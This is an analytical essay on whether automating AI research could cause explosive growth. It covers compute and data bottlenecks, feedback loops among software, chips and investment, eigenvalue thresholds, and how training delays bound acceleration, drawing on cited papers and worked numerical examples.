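Whitfill and Wu allow for the possibility that researchers can learn about a large run from smaller ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain of this kind wouldn't change the threshold. To sustain an acceleration when σ is below one, AI researchers would have to keep learning to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

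### Gains that need larger training runs

Even if experiments cost nothing, the laboratory would still have to train the finished model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found evidence that much of the past progress in algorithms depended on the growth of T. The paper set out to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy.

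Most components made less than a twofold difference. The tested changes included the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so estimating the total from individual improvements overstates it.

The advantage of the Transformer grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023:

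| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger training runs. In a small run of 10^16 operations, all the changes together might have produced only about a 20-fold gain.

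Some of what analysts measured as algorithmic progress thus came from older inventions becoming more useful as laboratories bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate depends on the baseline, since a series of ever larger modern models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. An analyst who divides the 63 percent rate by the growth of research effort credits researchers with gains that came from chips, and so overestimates r.

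The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the comparison with 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made LSTMs scale better, and they did not study post-2023 advances such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by changes that help only at larger scale.

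Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what would happen if every improvement needed more training compute. Let A stand for the quality of algorithms, and let capability be

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing, because capability can't exceed T². With A at 1,000, doubling T to 200 raises capability to 40,000, because the algorithms are already good enough to use the extra chips.

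The feedback also weakens when A passes T. Suppose the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.4, and a one percent rise in capability raises the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.8 percent. While A is below T, the feedback strength is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and progress accelerates. Once A passes T, better algorithms no longer raise capability, so the feedback strength falls to 0.4 and the acceleration ends.

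Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply a related idea to METR's time horizons. They assume that algorithmic progress follows investment in computing, so a slowdown in computing slows the growth of horizons in proportion. Under OpenAI's own computing projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Because the model rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption, this delay is not evidence that compute limits progress.

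Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that made better use of a fixed budget, although academic laboratories do some of this. AI researchers with no prospect of more chips would look for different improvements. Epoch AI agrees that this is possible but suspects that such improvements are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found more of them already. This argument is weaker if hardly anyone was looking for them.

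### How much progress comes from data

Some gains attributed to better algorithms may also come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the newer Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code designed to improve its test results. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure internet forums, but the tests don't measure that knowledge. Some of the measured gain in efficiency therefore came from choosing data closer to the tests.

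Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly by training small models on different combinations of model designs and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, replacing the oldest text with the newest improved results on a set of fairly easy tests as much as using 12 times as much computing. Replacing the oldest design with the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times as much. Both changes together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, well below the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

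Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. Many advances in model design also made large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence that data has been important than that it accounts for three quarters of progress at the leading laboratories.

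If data is the main source of progress, its effect on acceleration depends on where new data comes from. Selecting the best pages from the web uses up a finite supply. Paying experts to write examples takes time and money, and faster algorithm research doesn't produce more experts. In either case, data could limit progress no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory has.

However, much of the work on data is itself research. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers could test text collections by training models on them, just as they would test algorithms. This would require experimental compute, so his reply works only if E is not the limit. AI can also generate synthetic data and help build the practice problems used in reinforcement learning. Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can replace new human text, which is probably the most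 important unknown in the argument about data.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The effects of labour and computing are hard to separate using data on past spending because laboratories increased both at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Using extra AI labour instead of extra people would make this experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both doubled.

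The equation behind the σ table gives a way to compare the three answers. If the gain from extra labour alone times the gain from extra computing alone equals the gain from increasing both together, σ is one, whatever weight each input has. If the product is smaller, σ is below one, and if it is larger, σ is above one.

Large changes make the test much more informative. With equal weights, doubling each input separately gives gains whose product is about 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 2.1 at σ = 2, compared with 2 for doubling both together. Managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish these values. With tenfold increases, the products are about 3.3 and 19, compared with 10. Few laboratories could give a team ten times as many people, but many could give it ten times as much AI labour. They would need to run the test long enough for teams to adapt, since Forethought expects labour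 to replace computing more easily once researchers have reorganized their work.

Measurements of σ from small projects may not apply to the largest models. Ho and Whitfill propose checking how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs carry over to large ones, and running separate experiments to isolate the effect of data. If the algorithms that did best in small runs also reliably did best in large ones, a fixed stock of chips would support far more useful experiments than E/T suggests. But a test at the frontier requires a training run of that size, and only a few companies have enough chips for one.

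## Adding chips, output and investment

The world's stock of AI computing doubled about every seven months in the years after 2022, as Davidson and colleagues note in their VoxEU column. AI can help design better chips, and if it raises output across the economy, there is more money to buy them. The software-only equation leaves out both feedback loops.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper, Davidson and colleagues combine all the loops in one model. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising without outside help. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. With the paper's numbers, AI would have to take over surprisingly little human work for growth to become explosive.

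### Two technologies that help each other

Start with software and chips, each with a fixed research staff. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps chip designers, who do much of their work by simulation. Write H for the amount of computing a dollar buys. Then

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = a\,H^{\phi_A}A^{-\beta_A}, \qquad \frac{\dot{H}}{H} = h\,A^{\phi_H}H^{-\beta_H}$$

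where a and h are constants. The spillover φ_A is the percentage by which software progress speeds up when chips get one percent better, and φ_H is the same for the effect of software on chips. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in its own field. Since both are positive, neither technology could accelerate without the other.

Software progress speeds up as long as φ_A g_H is larger than β_A g_A, and chip progress speeds up as long as φ_H g_A is larger than β_H g_H. For both to happen at once, the ratio of chip growth to software growth has to lie above β_A/φ_A and below φ_H/β_H. There is room between these two limits only if

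$$\phi_A\,\phi_H > \beta_A\,\beta_H$$

So growth explodes when the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the diminishing returns. If there is a gap between the limits, the growth rates move into it on their own, because the technology that has run ahead slows down while the other speeds up.

In an invented example, β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, so the two values multiply to 0.2. If a one percent improvement in chips speeds up software progress by 0.5 percent, and a one percent improvement in software speeds up chip progress by 0.3 percent, the spillovers multiply to 0.15. This is less than 0.2, so progress fades. If both effects are 0.5 percent, the spillovers multiply to 0.25 and progress accelerates. A strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but if either is zero, there is no loop.

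### The rule for a whole network

With more than two technologies, an improvement in one can feed back into it by many routes, so multiplying two numbers is no longer enough. Davidson and colleagues therefore put all the effects in a grid, or matrix. Each entry is the percentage improvement in one technology that eventually follows from a one percent improvement in another, after allowing for diminishing returns in the field that benefits.

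As a small improvement passes through the grid repeatedly, the mix of improvements eventually settles into fixed proportions. Each further pass then multiplies all of them by the same factor, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Growth is explosive if this factor exceeds one.

In the invented example with spillovers of 0.5, a one percent improvement in software eventually makes chips 2.5 percent better, because 0.5 divided by 0.2 is 2.5. Those chips then make software 1.25 percent better. Together, the two steps multiply the original improvement by 1.25, so the eigenvalue is the square root of 1.25, or about 1.12. With the weaker spillover of 0.3, the resulting software improvement is only 0.75 percent, and the eigenvalue is about 0.87.

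A technology raises the eigenvalue only if its benefits feed back into AI progress. AI might transform the design of medicines, for instance, but better medicines do little for AI research directly. They could still raise the eigenvalue by increasing economic output, some of which pays for chips.

### Why automation creates an investment loop

Even in an economy without AI, output feeds back into itself because people invest part of what they produce in machines, which raise output. This feedback is weak because machines need people to work with. If labour receives about 60 percent of income, standard growth models imply that doubling the number of machines with the same workforce multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of about 32 percent. But wear and tear doubles, so growth eventually stops unless technology improves.

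With AI, an economy can use its output to add labour as well as machines. If AI did half of the work that people do now, doubling the machines and chips together would raise output by about 62 percent. If AI did all of it, output would double. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because the machines could then reproduce themselves.

Automated research strengthens this loop because a dollar spent on AI labour can then bring returns in several ways. The AI may produce goods, improve the chips it runs on, or find a better algorithm for its successor. In the VoxEU column, Davidson and colleagues write that growth crosses the threshold and becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

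### The condition with numbers

AI labour is the stock of inference compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or KA. If the economy spends a constant share of its output Y on chips, then K grows at g_H + g_Y, because both better chips and a bigger budget add computing. AI labour therefore grows at

$$x = g_A + g_H + g_Y$$

Suppose AI does a share α of the tasks in a sector and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. A one percent rise in AI labour then raises the total labour in that sector by α percent. In a research sector, multiplying by r gives the eventual improvement in technology. With α_A for software research, α_H for chip research, α_B for research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and α_Y for the production of goods and services, growth is explosive if

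$$\alpha_A + 5\,\alpha_H + 0.53\,\alpha_B + \alpha_Y > 1$$

The left-hand side is the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises in response to an initial one percent rise. Because every loop runs through AI labour, the eigenvalue rule reduces to this sum. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the sum equals software's r, so the threshold is the same as in the software-only loop.

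The weights for software and chips are the values of r from the historical data, about 1 for software and 5 for chips. For general research, r is 0.32, and dividing it by labour's 60 percent share of income gives a weight of 0.53. The division accounts for ordinary investment, because higher productivity raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. Goods production has a weight of 1 because AI labour there adds to output directly.

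The table works out the sum for two cases.

| Sector | Weight | 13 percent of tasks everywhere | All of software research, 5 percent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Goods production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 0.98 | 1.33 |

With equal automation everywhere, the sum reaches one at 13.3 percent of tasks, which Davidson and colleagues round to 13. Two thirds of it comes from chip research. Automating a task there counts five times as much as automating one in goods production and more than nine times as much as one in general research. (The VoxEU column says ten times for goods production, which doesn't match the weights.)

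Growth also rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. The same team calculates that automating 8 percent of all tasks would double the long-run growth rate of output. Automating another 5 percent of all tasks would make the growth rate keep rising indefinitely.

The software-first case, in which AI automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, is closer to what AI laboratories are trying to do. Software research alone brings the sum exactly to the threshold, and small contributions from the rest of the economy push it over. When r for software is near one, even a modest contribution from another loop, such as chips, can therefore determine whether the sum passes the threshold.

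### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the software-first case, the model reaches a singularity in about six years. With equal automation in every sector, it takes about 16 years at 15 percent of tasks and 9 years at 20 percent. (The main text of the paper swaps these last two figures, while the note to its chart has them the right way round.)

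Growth explodes soonest in the software-first case, even though its sum is 1.33, compared with 1.51 for 20 percent automation everywhere. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start. The computing needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year, while the world economy grows by a few percent. Full automation of software applies AI labour to the technology that is already improving fastest.

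At 15 percent, the sum is only 1.13, so a small error in the weights could remove the singularity. The six-year result has a larger margin, but much of it depends on assumptions the authors consider doubtful. In the column, they call it an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### If some tasks stay human

The most important of these assumptions is that the elasticity of substitution (σ) equals one. A given percentage increase in AI labour then always raises total labour by the same percentage, however scarce people become relative to AI. If σ is below one, the remaining human tasks come to limit total labour, which Davidson and colleagues call endogenous dampening.

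The effect can be severe. Suppose AI does 5 percent of the tasks in a sector, each task starts with the same amount of labour, and σ is 0.5. At first, a one percent increase in AI labour raises the sector's total labour by 0.05 percent. After AI labour has grown tenfold, a further one percent increase raises the total by only about 0.005 percent, unless AI has learned to do more tasks.

The working paper extends the model to cover such bottlenecks, and its authors conclude that explosive growth survives if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The equation for a laboratory with two tasks shows how fast that is. For AI's contribution to hold steady, the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks has to grow at

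$$(1-\sigma) \times \text{the growth rate of AI labour per person}$$

The table applies this rule to a sector where AI begins with 5 percent of the tasks.

| AI labour per person, compared with the start | Tasks AI must do at σ = 0.5 | Tasks AI must do at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 14% | 8% |
| 100 times | 34% | 12% |
| 1,000 times | 62% | 17% |

The requirement looks manageable at σ = 0.8. At σ = 0.5, the software-first case's assumption of "5 percent elsewhere" soon stops being modest, because AI would have to do most of the work in chip research, general research and goods production by the time its labour had grown a thousandfold. AI labour grows at an increasing rate in an explosion, so the automation of new tasks has to speed up too. If machines took over a constant fraction of tasks each year, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, growth would only be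 steady.

Automation might well speed up, because the same AI progress that adds labour also adds abilities. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that this happens quickly enough in AI research, but they don't cover laboratories that develop new chip materials, or nursing and construction. If AI's abilities spread slowly in those fields, the extra 0.33 in the software-first case gradually disappears, and the sum returns to the r for software alone.

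Experiments create a bottleneck inside software research as well. With chips fixed and a weight of one third on labour, this bottleneck raises the threshold for r to 3 even at σ = 1. The threshold is much easier to meet if the stock of chips grows, because experimental compute then grows too.

If r for software is one and automation elsewhere stays at 5 percent, a 1 percent rise in the stock of chips eventually improves software by 1.5 percent, so AI labour rises by 2.5 percent. The other sectors turn this into 0.82 percent more chips. That is less than the initial 1 percent, so progress fades, but automating a little over 6 percent of tasks elsewhere would be enough to sustain it. So if the need for chips in experiments makes a software-only explosion doubtful, it also matters how soon AI will help to supply chips.

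### How much depends on the returns for chips

The model's result would be much less striking if chip research did not have such a large weight. The next table varies r for software and for chips and holds everything else fixed.

| r for software | r for chips | Share of tasks needed everywhere | Sum in the software-first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 19% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
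| 2 | 5 | 12% | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 14% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 0.63 |

The 13 percent threshold is sensitive to chips and hardly depends on software, while the reverse is true of the software-first case. The r of 2.6 comes from Intel's research alone. Recent plans make an r of 1 plausible, though it may seem too pessimistic given the industry's record. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, quotes C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, on the company's next generation of chips. It is due to enter volume production in 2028 and to fit close to 20 percent more onto a given area than the one that entered volume production at the end of 2025.

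That is an improvement of 6 to 8 percent a year, down from 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. If research effort still grows by 6.8 percent a year, dividing the rate of improvement by the growth in effort gives an r of about one. This estimate is based on a single step by one company, and density leaves out gains from better circuit design and faster memory. But the weight of 5 is based on four decades of shrinking transistors, and there is little reason to expect progress to be as fast in the next decade.

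In their 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues adjust the same starting value, r = 5, in several steps. Thinking may account for only about 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also allow laboratories to train smarter models, not just run more copies of them, and this might double r to 6. The authors then lower it to about 4 because easy improvements run out, and lower it again by an unspecified amount because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching physical limits. They still consider r for chips comfortably above one. That conclusion depends heavily on the doubling for smarter models, which is the hardest step to check.

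No one has yet tested the whole condition against data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future research estimate a threshold that includes economic feedback loops, and model software, hardware and data as separate research sectors.

### Money becomes chips slowly

The simulation's investment rates are also unrealistic. This affects the dates it produces more than the threshold, because investment that is a constant share of output grows at the same rate as output, whether the share is 1 percent or 10 percent.

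In reality, AI's share of total spending has been growing. A stock of chips that doubles every seven months more than triples each year, much faster than growth in output and improvements in chips could explain. The share can't rise indefinitely, and an analyst who treats its rise as feedback from AI's contribution to output would overestimate the investment loop. Investors might also spend far more if they expected AI to transform the economy. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a model that links AI automation to the wider economy, and reports that it supports much larger investments in AI.

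Spending also takes time to add computing power, whereas in the equations higher output adds chips immediately. According to Nenni, Wei said in April 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. A six-year path to a singularity leaves time for one generation of new factories, or two at most.

TSMC's plans show the same lag. Its investment rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, but TrendForce reports that Wei expected 2026 spending to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027. In the meantime, TSMC is trying to get more out of its existing factories. Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, reports that another new factory won't start production until the first half of 2028. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, reports that Wei said demand had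 already outstripped supply, so money isn't the immediate constraint.

If the delay meant that extra output bought no extra chips at all, only the terms for software and chip research would remain. The sum in the software-first case would fall from 1.33 to 1.25, and equal automation would need to reach 17 percent of tasks instead of 13. The investment loop therefore contributes little to crossing the threshold in this model. But better chip designs also need factories, often with new equipment. If neither new factories nor new designs arrived in time, the sum would be exactly one, and the outcome would again depend on whether r for software is slightly above or below one.

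Burtsev separates what software could do from what the available chips can run. In one scenario, an advanced stage of AI needs 100 times as much computing as an earlier stage, and capacity grows by 25 percent a year. If software were the only limit, moving from the earlier stage to the later one would take just under 12 years. If the world starts with twice the computing that the earlier stage requires, it won't have enough chips for the later stage for nearly 16 years. If it starts with eight times what the earlier stage requires, chips don't cause any delay. A chip shortage postpones the use of better AI, but it doesn't by itself change the ratio that determines whether gains reinforce one another.

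### Odds for each loop

In their 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues estimate the odds that each of three loops could sustain an acceleration alone once AI has fully automated the work. They put the odds at roughly 50 percent for software, about 65 percent for chip technology (the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC), and about 80 percent for chip production, where AI and robots also build the factories.

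Chip production gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. This makes r at least close to one before any technology improves, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could pull r below one, but innovation has historically more than made up for such scarcity. The argument is convincing for a world that already has robots able to build and run a chip factory without people, which is a demanding condition.

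To combine loops, the authors add up their values of r, as the condition above does when every α is one. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together and at about 90 percent for all three loops. If the separate odds were independent, the chance that at least one loop could sustain itself would be 82 percent for the pair and 96 percent for all three, even before counting any help the loops give one another. The authors' estimates are lower because they treat the loops as correlated. If more computing turned out not to make AI much smarter, both chip loops would be weaker, and if greater intelligence did little for research, all three would be.

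All of these percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and they come from a research note whose authors had limited confidence in its methods. The ranking is easier to defend than the numbers. The loops more likely to sustain an acceleration are also likely to start later. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will automate software research first and chip production last, and the delays lengthen in the same order, from the time it takes to train a new model to the time it takes to build a factory.

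### Laboratories that learn from one another

The eigenvalue rule also applies to organisations. Burtsev builds a matrix with each laboratory's own ratio of gain to difficulty on the diagonal. The other entries show how much each laboratory benefits from progress at the others. For the two laboratories that each had a ratio of 0.7 and gained 0.4 from the other, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so the pair passes the threshold although neither does so alone.

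Burtsev compares three hypothetical research environments, using the scale on which 1 is the limit of current methods. The table gives the time until the leading actor in each reaches 0.5, which stands for human-level AI, and 0.8, which stands for AI well beyond it. The environments also differ in research effort and in how long an improvement takes to help with later research.

| Environment | Research effort | Delay | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 | Years between |
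|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange between weaker laboratories | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs of countries | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The competing blocs put in the most effort and reach 0.5 first. The open laboratories put in the least, and none is above the threshold alone, but they reach 0.8 almost a year before the blocs. Exchange can therefore matter more than effort, but we can't tell from this how much it matters in reality, because Burtsev chose all the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and changed several at once.

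Exchange between laboratories moves the threshold only if it runs in both directions. Suppose a leading laboratory has a ratio of 0.9 on its own and a follower has 0.7. If the follower copies everything the leader does and the leader learns nothing in return, the follower improves faster, but the ratio for the pair stays at 0.9. If both learn from each other, the pair passes the threshold when the product of the two transfers exceeds 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, which is the same kind of rule as for software and chips. If the transfer to the follower is 0.6, the transfer back to the leader needs to be only just over 0.05. If the leader becomes more secretive and the transfer to the follower falls to 0.1, the transfer back must exceed 0.3.

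## Allowing for the time each round takes and for upper limits

In every equation so far, A rises as soon as researchers find a better algorithm, and AI immediately does more research. A real laboratory first has to test the algorithm, build it into a new model and train that model, which can take months. Ord calls the length of one round of feedback the generation time, by analogy with the time between human generations. It varies widely between feedback loops. An AI agent can rewrite the software that manages its own work in seconds, but improvements to pretraining take months to have an effect, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips would take decades.

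These delays don't stop growth from accelerating, but they make a singularity very unlikely and limit how suddenly an acceleration can unfold.

### Rounds of fixed and shrinking length

If A starts at 1 and follows the equation Ȧ = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive only at the end of each year, and each round adds A² to A, the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five years. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds for any finite gain per round, however large. It also holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

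A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the first round took 12 months and each later round took half as long as the one before (6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and so on), all the rounds together would take 24 months. The table assumes that AI doubles its level in every round.

| Months from the start | Every round takes 12 months | Rounds halve in length, down to 3 months | Rounds halve in length without limit |
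|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 23.25 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 24 | 4 | 16 | none (singularity) |
| 36 | 8 | 256 | none |
| 48 | 16 | 4,096 | none |

If no round can take less than three months, growth speeds up for less than two years and then settles into a steady exponential of 16-fold a year. If each round added a fixed amount instead of doubling the level, growth would eventually be linear.

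Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains from all the rounds add up without limit. Rounds can shrink toward zero too slowly to meet the first condition. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and a laboratory would finish more than 12,000 rounds in ten years, but there would be no date by which it had finished infinitely many. Gains can also shrink too fast to meet the second condition. If the first round adds 1 to A and each later round adds half as much as the one before, A never rises by more than 2. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are large enough, because their sum has no limit.

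A singularity depends almost entirely on the generation time, the length of each round, because bigger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to 1.5 and 0.75. An analyst who added up these doubling times, assuming they kept halving, would expect a singularity after a year, but by then the laboratory would have finished only two rounds and A would be eight times its starting level.

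Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an agent improving its own software tools, involve only a small part of what makes AI better, and they probably stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. He doesn't find the lack of a singularity reassuring in itself, because even a one-time tenfold speedup in research would produce a decade of progress every year.

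### Accelerating growth with no singularity

Growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity when improvements take effect at once. Ord's example is

$$\dot{A} = kA\log(A)$$

where k is a constant. The growth rate is k log(A), which keeps rising as A rises, but so slowly that A is finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord regards this as a narrow case, since duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily upset it. Once rounds have a minimum length, however, acceleration without a singularity becomes the normal result.

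The usual models leave out this possibility because Ȧ = bA^m gives exponential growth at m = 1 and a singularity at any higher m. Anyone who fits this equation to accelerating growth will therefore get a date at which A becomes infinite, whether or not the real process has one.

The next table compares a power law with a version of Ord's equation. Both start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10 percent a year and a feedback strength of 1.5.

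| Years from the start | Power law, Ȧ = 0.1A^1.5 | Logarithmic, Ȧ = 0.1A(1 + 0.5 ln A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 15 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 19 | 400 | 24 |
| 20 | none (singularity) | 31 |
| 30 | none | 1,057 |

After five years, the two differ by less than 1 percent. In the logarithmic case, the feedback strength falls from 1.5 to 1.3 by year ten and keeps approaching one without reaching it. So a feedback strength above one doesn't imply a singularity.

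Finite data can't show whether growth will reach a singularity without an assumption about the form of the equation, because a singularity depends on how A behaves all the way to infinity. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), which has no singularity even though the growth looks explosive. He still counts a measured feedback strength above one as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests also checking whether that strength is rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink.

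The 1960 population forecast in *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, used a curve with an exponent m of about 2. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, reports that the forecast was based on 24 estimates covering nearly two thousand years, and that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, by Gibbs (2026), quotes the biologist Joel Cohen, who says the date had a margin of error of five and a half years. A margin like this accounts for imprecise data but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

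Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on the same curve, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Because a pregnancy takes nine months, human generation time would have slowed growth below the curve before 2026 even if birth rates had stayed high, but birth rates fell before that limit was reached.

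### How much training time slows an acceleration

Delays also matter long before anything approaches infinity. Burtsev shows that they cap the speed at which gains reinforce one another. If the ratio of recursive gain to rising difficulty is 1.2, a small gain can come back at most 1.2 times as large after each round, no matter how much research the laboratory does in the meantime. The highest rate at which it can compound is

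$$\frac{\ln(\text{ratio})}{\text{delay}}$$

Suppose the delay is half a year and progress makes research about 2.7 times as hard each year. Without the delay, a small gain would compound at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, and a tenfold increase in the pace of research would raise this to 200 percent. With the delay, the same increase raises the rate only from 13 to 30 percent, and no amount of research can raise it above 36 percent. Cutting the delay to one month would raise that limit to about 220 percent. A laboratory that already does a lot of research therefore gains more from shorter rounds than from more research.

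More efficient algorithms could shorten training. Eth and Davidson give an example in which training runs take two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. A laboratory could use a factor of three to cut training to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. They also argue that today's training times are partly a choice. When progress is very fast, models soon become outdated, so a laboratory has more reason to finish training early. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no new training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

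Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay. In its central case, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.25 when λ = 1. Doubling the pace of the entire process also requires halving the training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of the pace then takes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. If efficiency had to double only once, retraining would raise the number to two, so the fastest accelerations are slowed by the largest proportion.

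This calculation assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation came as a surprise, training runs would still be long. Forethought modeled this case in a simple spreadsheet, with software initially improving about ten times as fast as it does today. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach a singularity.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
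|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Every row ends in a singularity only because the spreadsheet lets AI retrain continuously, with no minimum time for a round. By Ord's theorem, any minimum would remove the singularity, so these figures are more useful for comparing delays than for predicting where progress ends up. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

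### Where an acceleration would end

Jones's equation sets no upper limit on A, since r stays the same however many times A has doubled. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the best that a fixed stock of chips allows, and to reach zero at that limit, where more research would add nothing.

They see no good reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Training such an AI would probably have taken far more computing than a human brain is estimated to use in growing to adulthood, which implies that much more efficient learning is possible. These estimates are very rough, but the argument holds if they are right within a few orders of magnitude.

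Ord distinguishes several ceilings, many of them well below the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same chips. An acceleration could also stall earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it. Different accelerations may therefore end at different levels.

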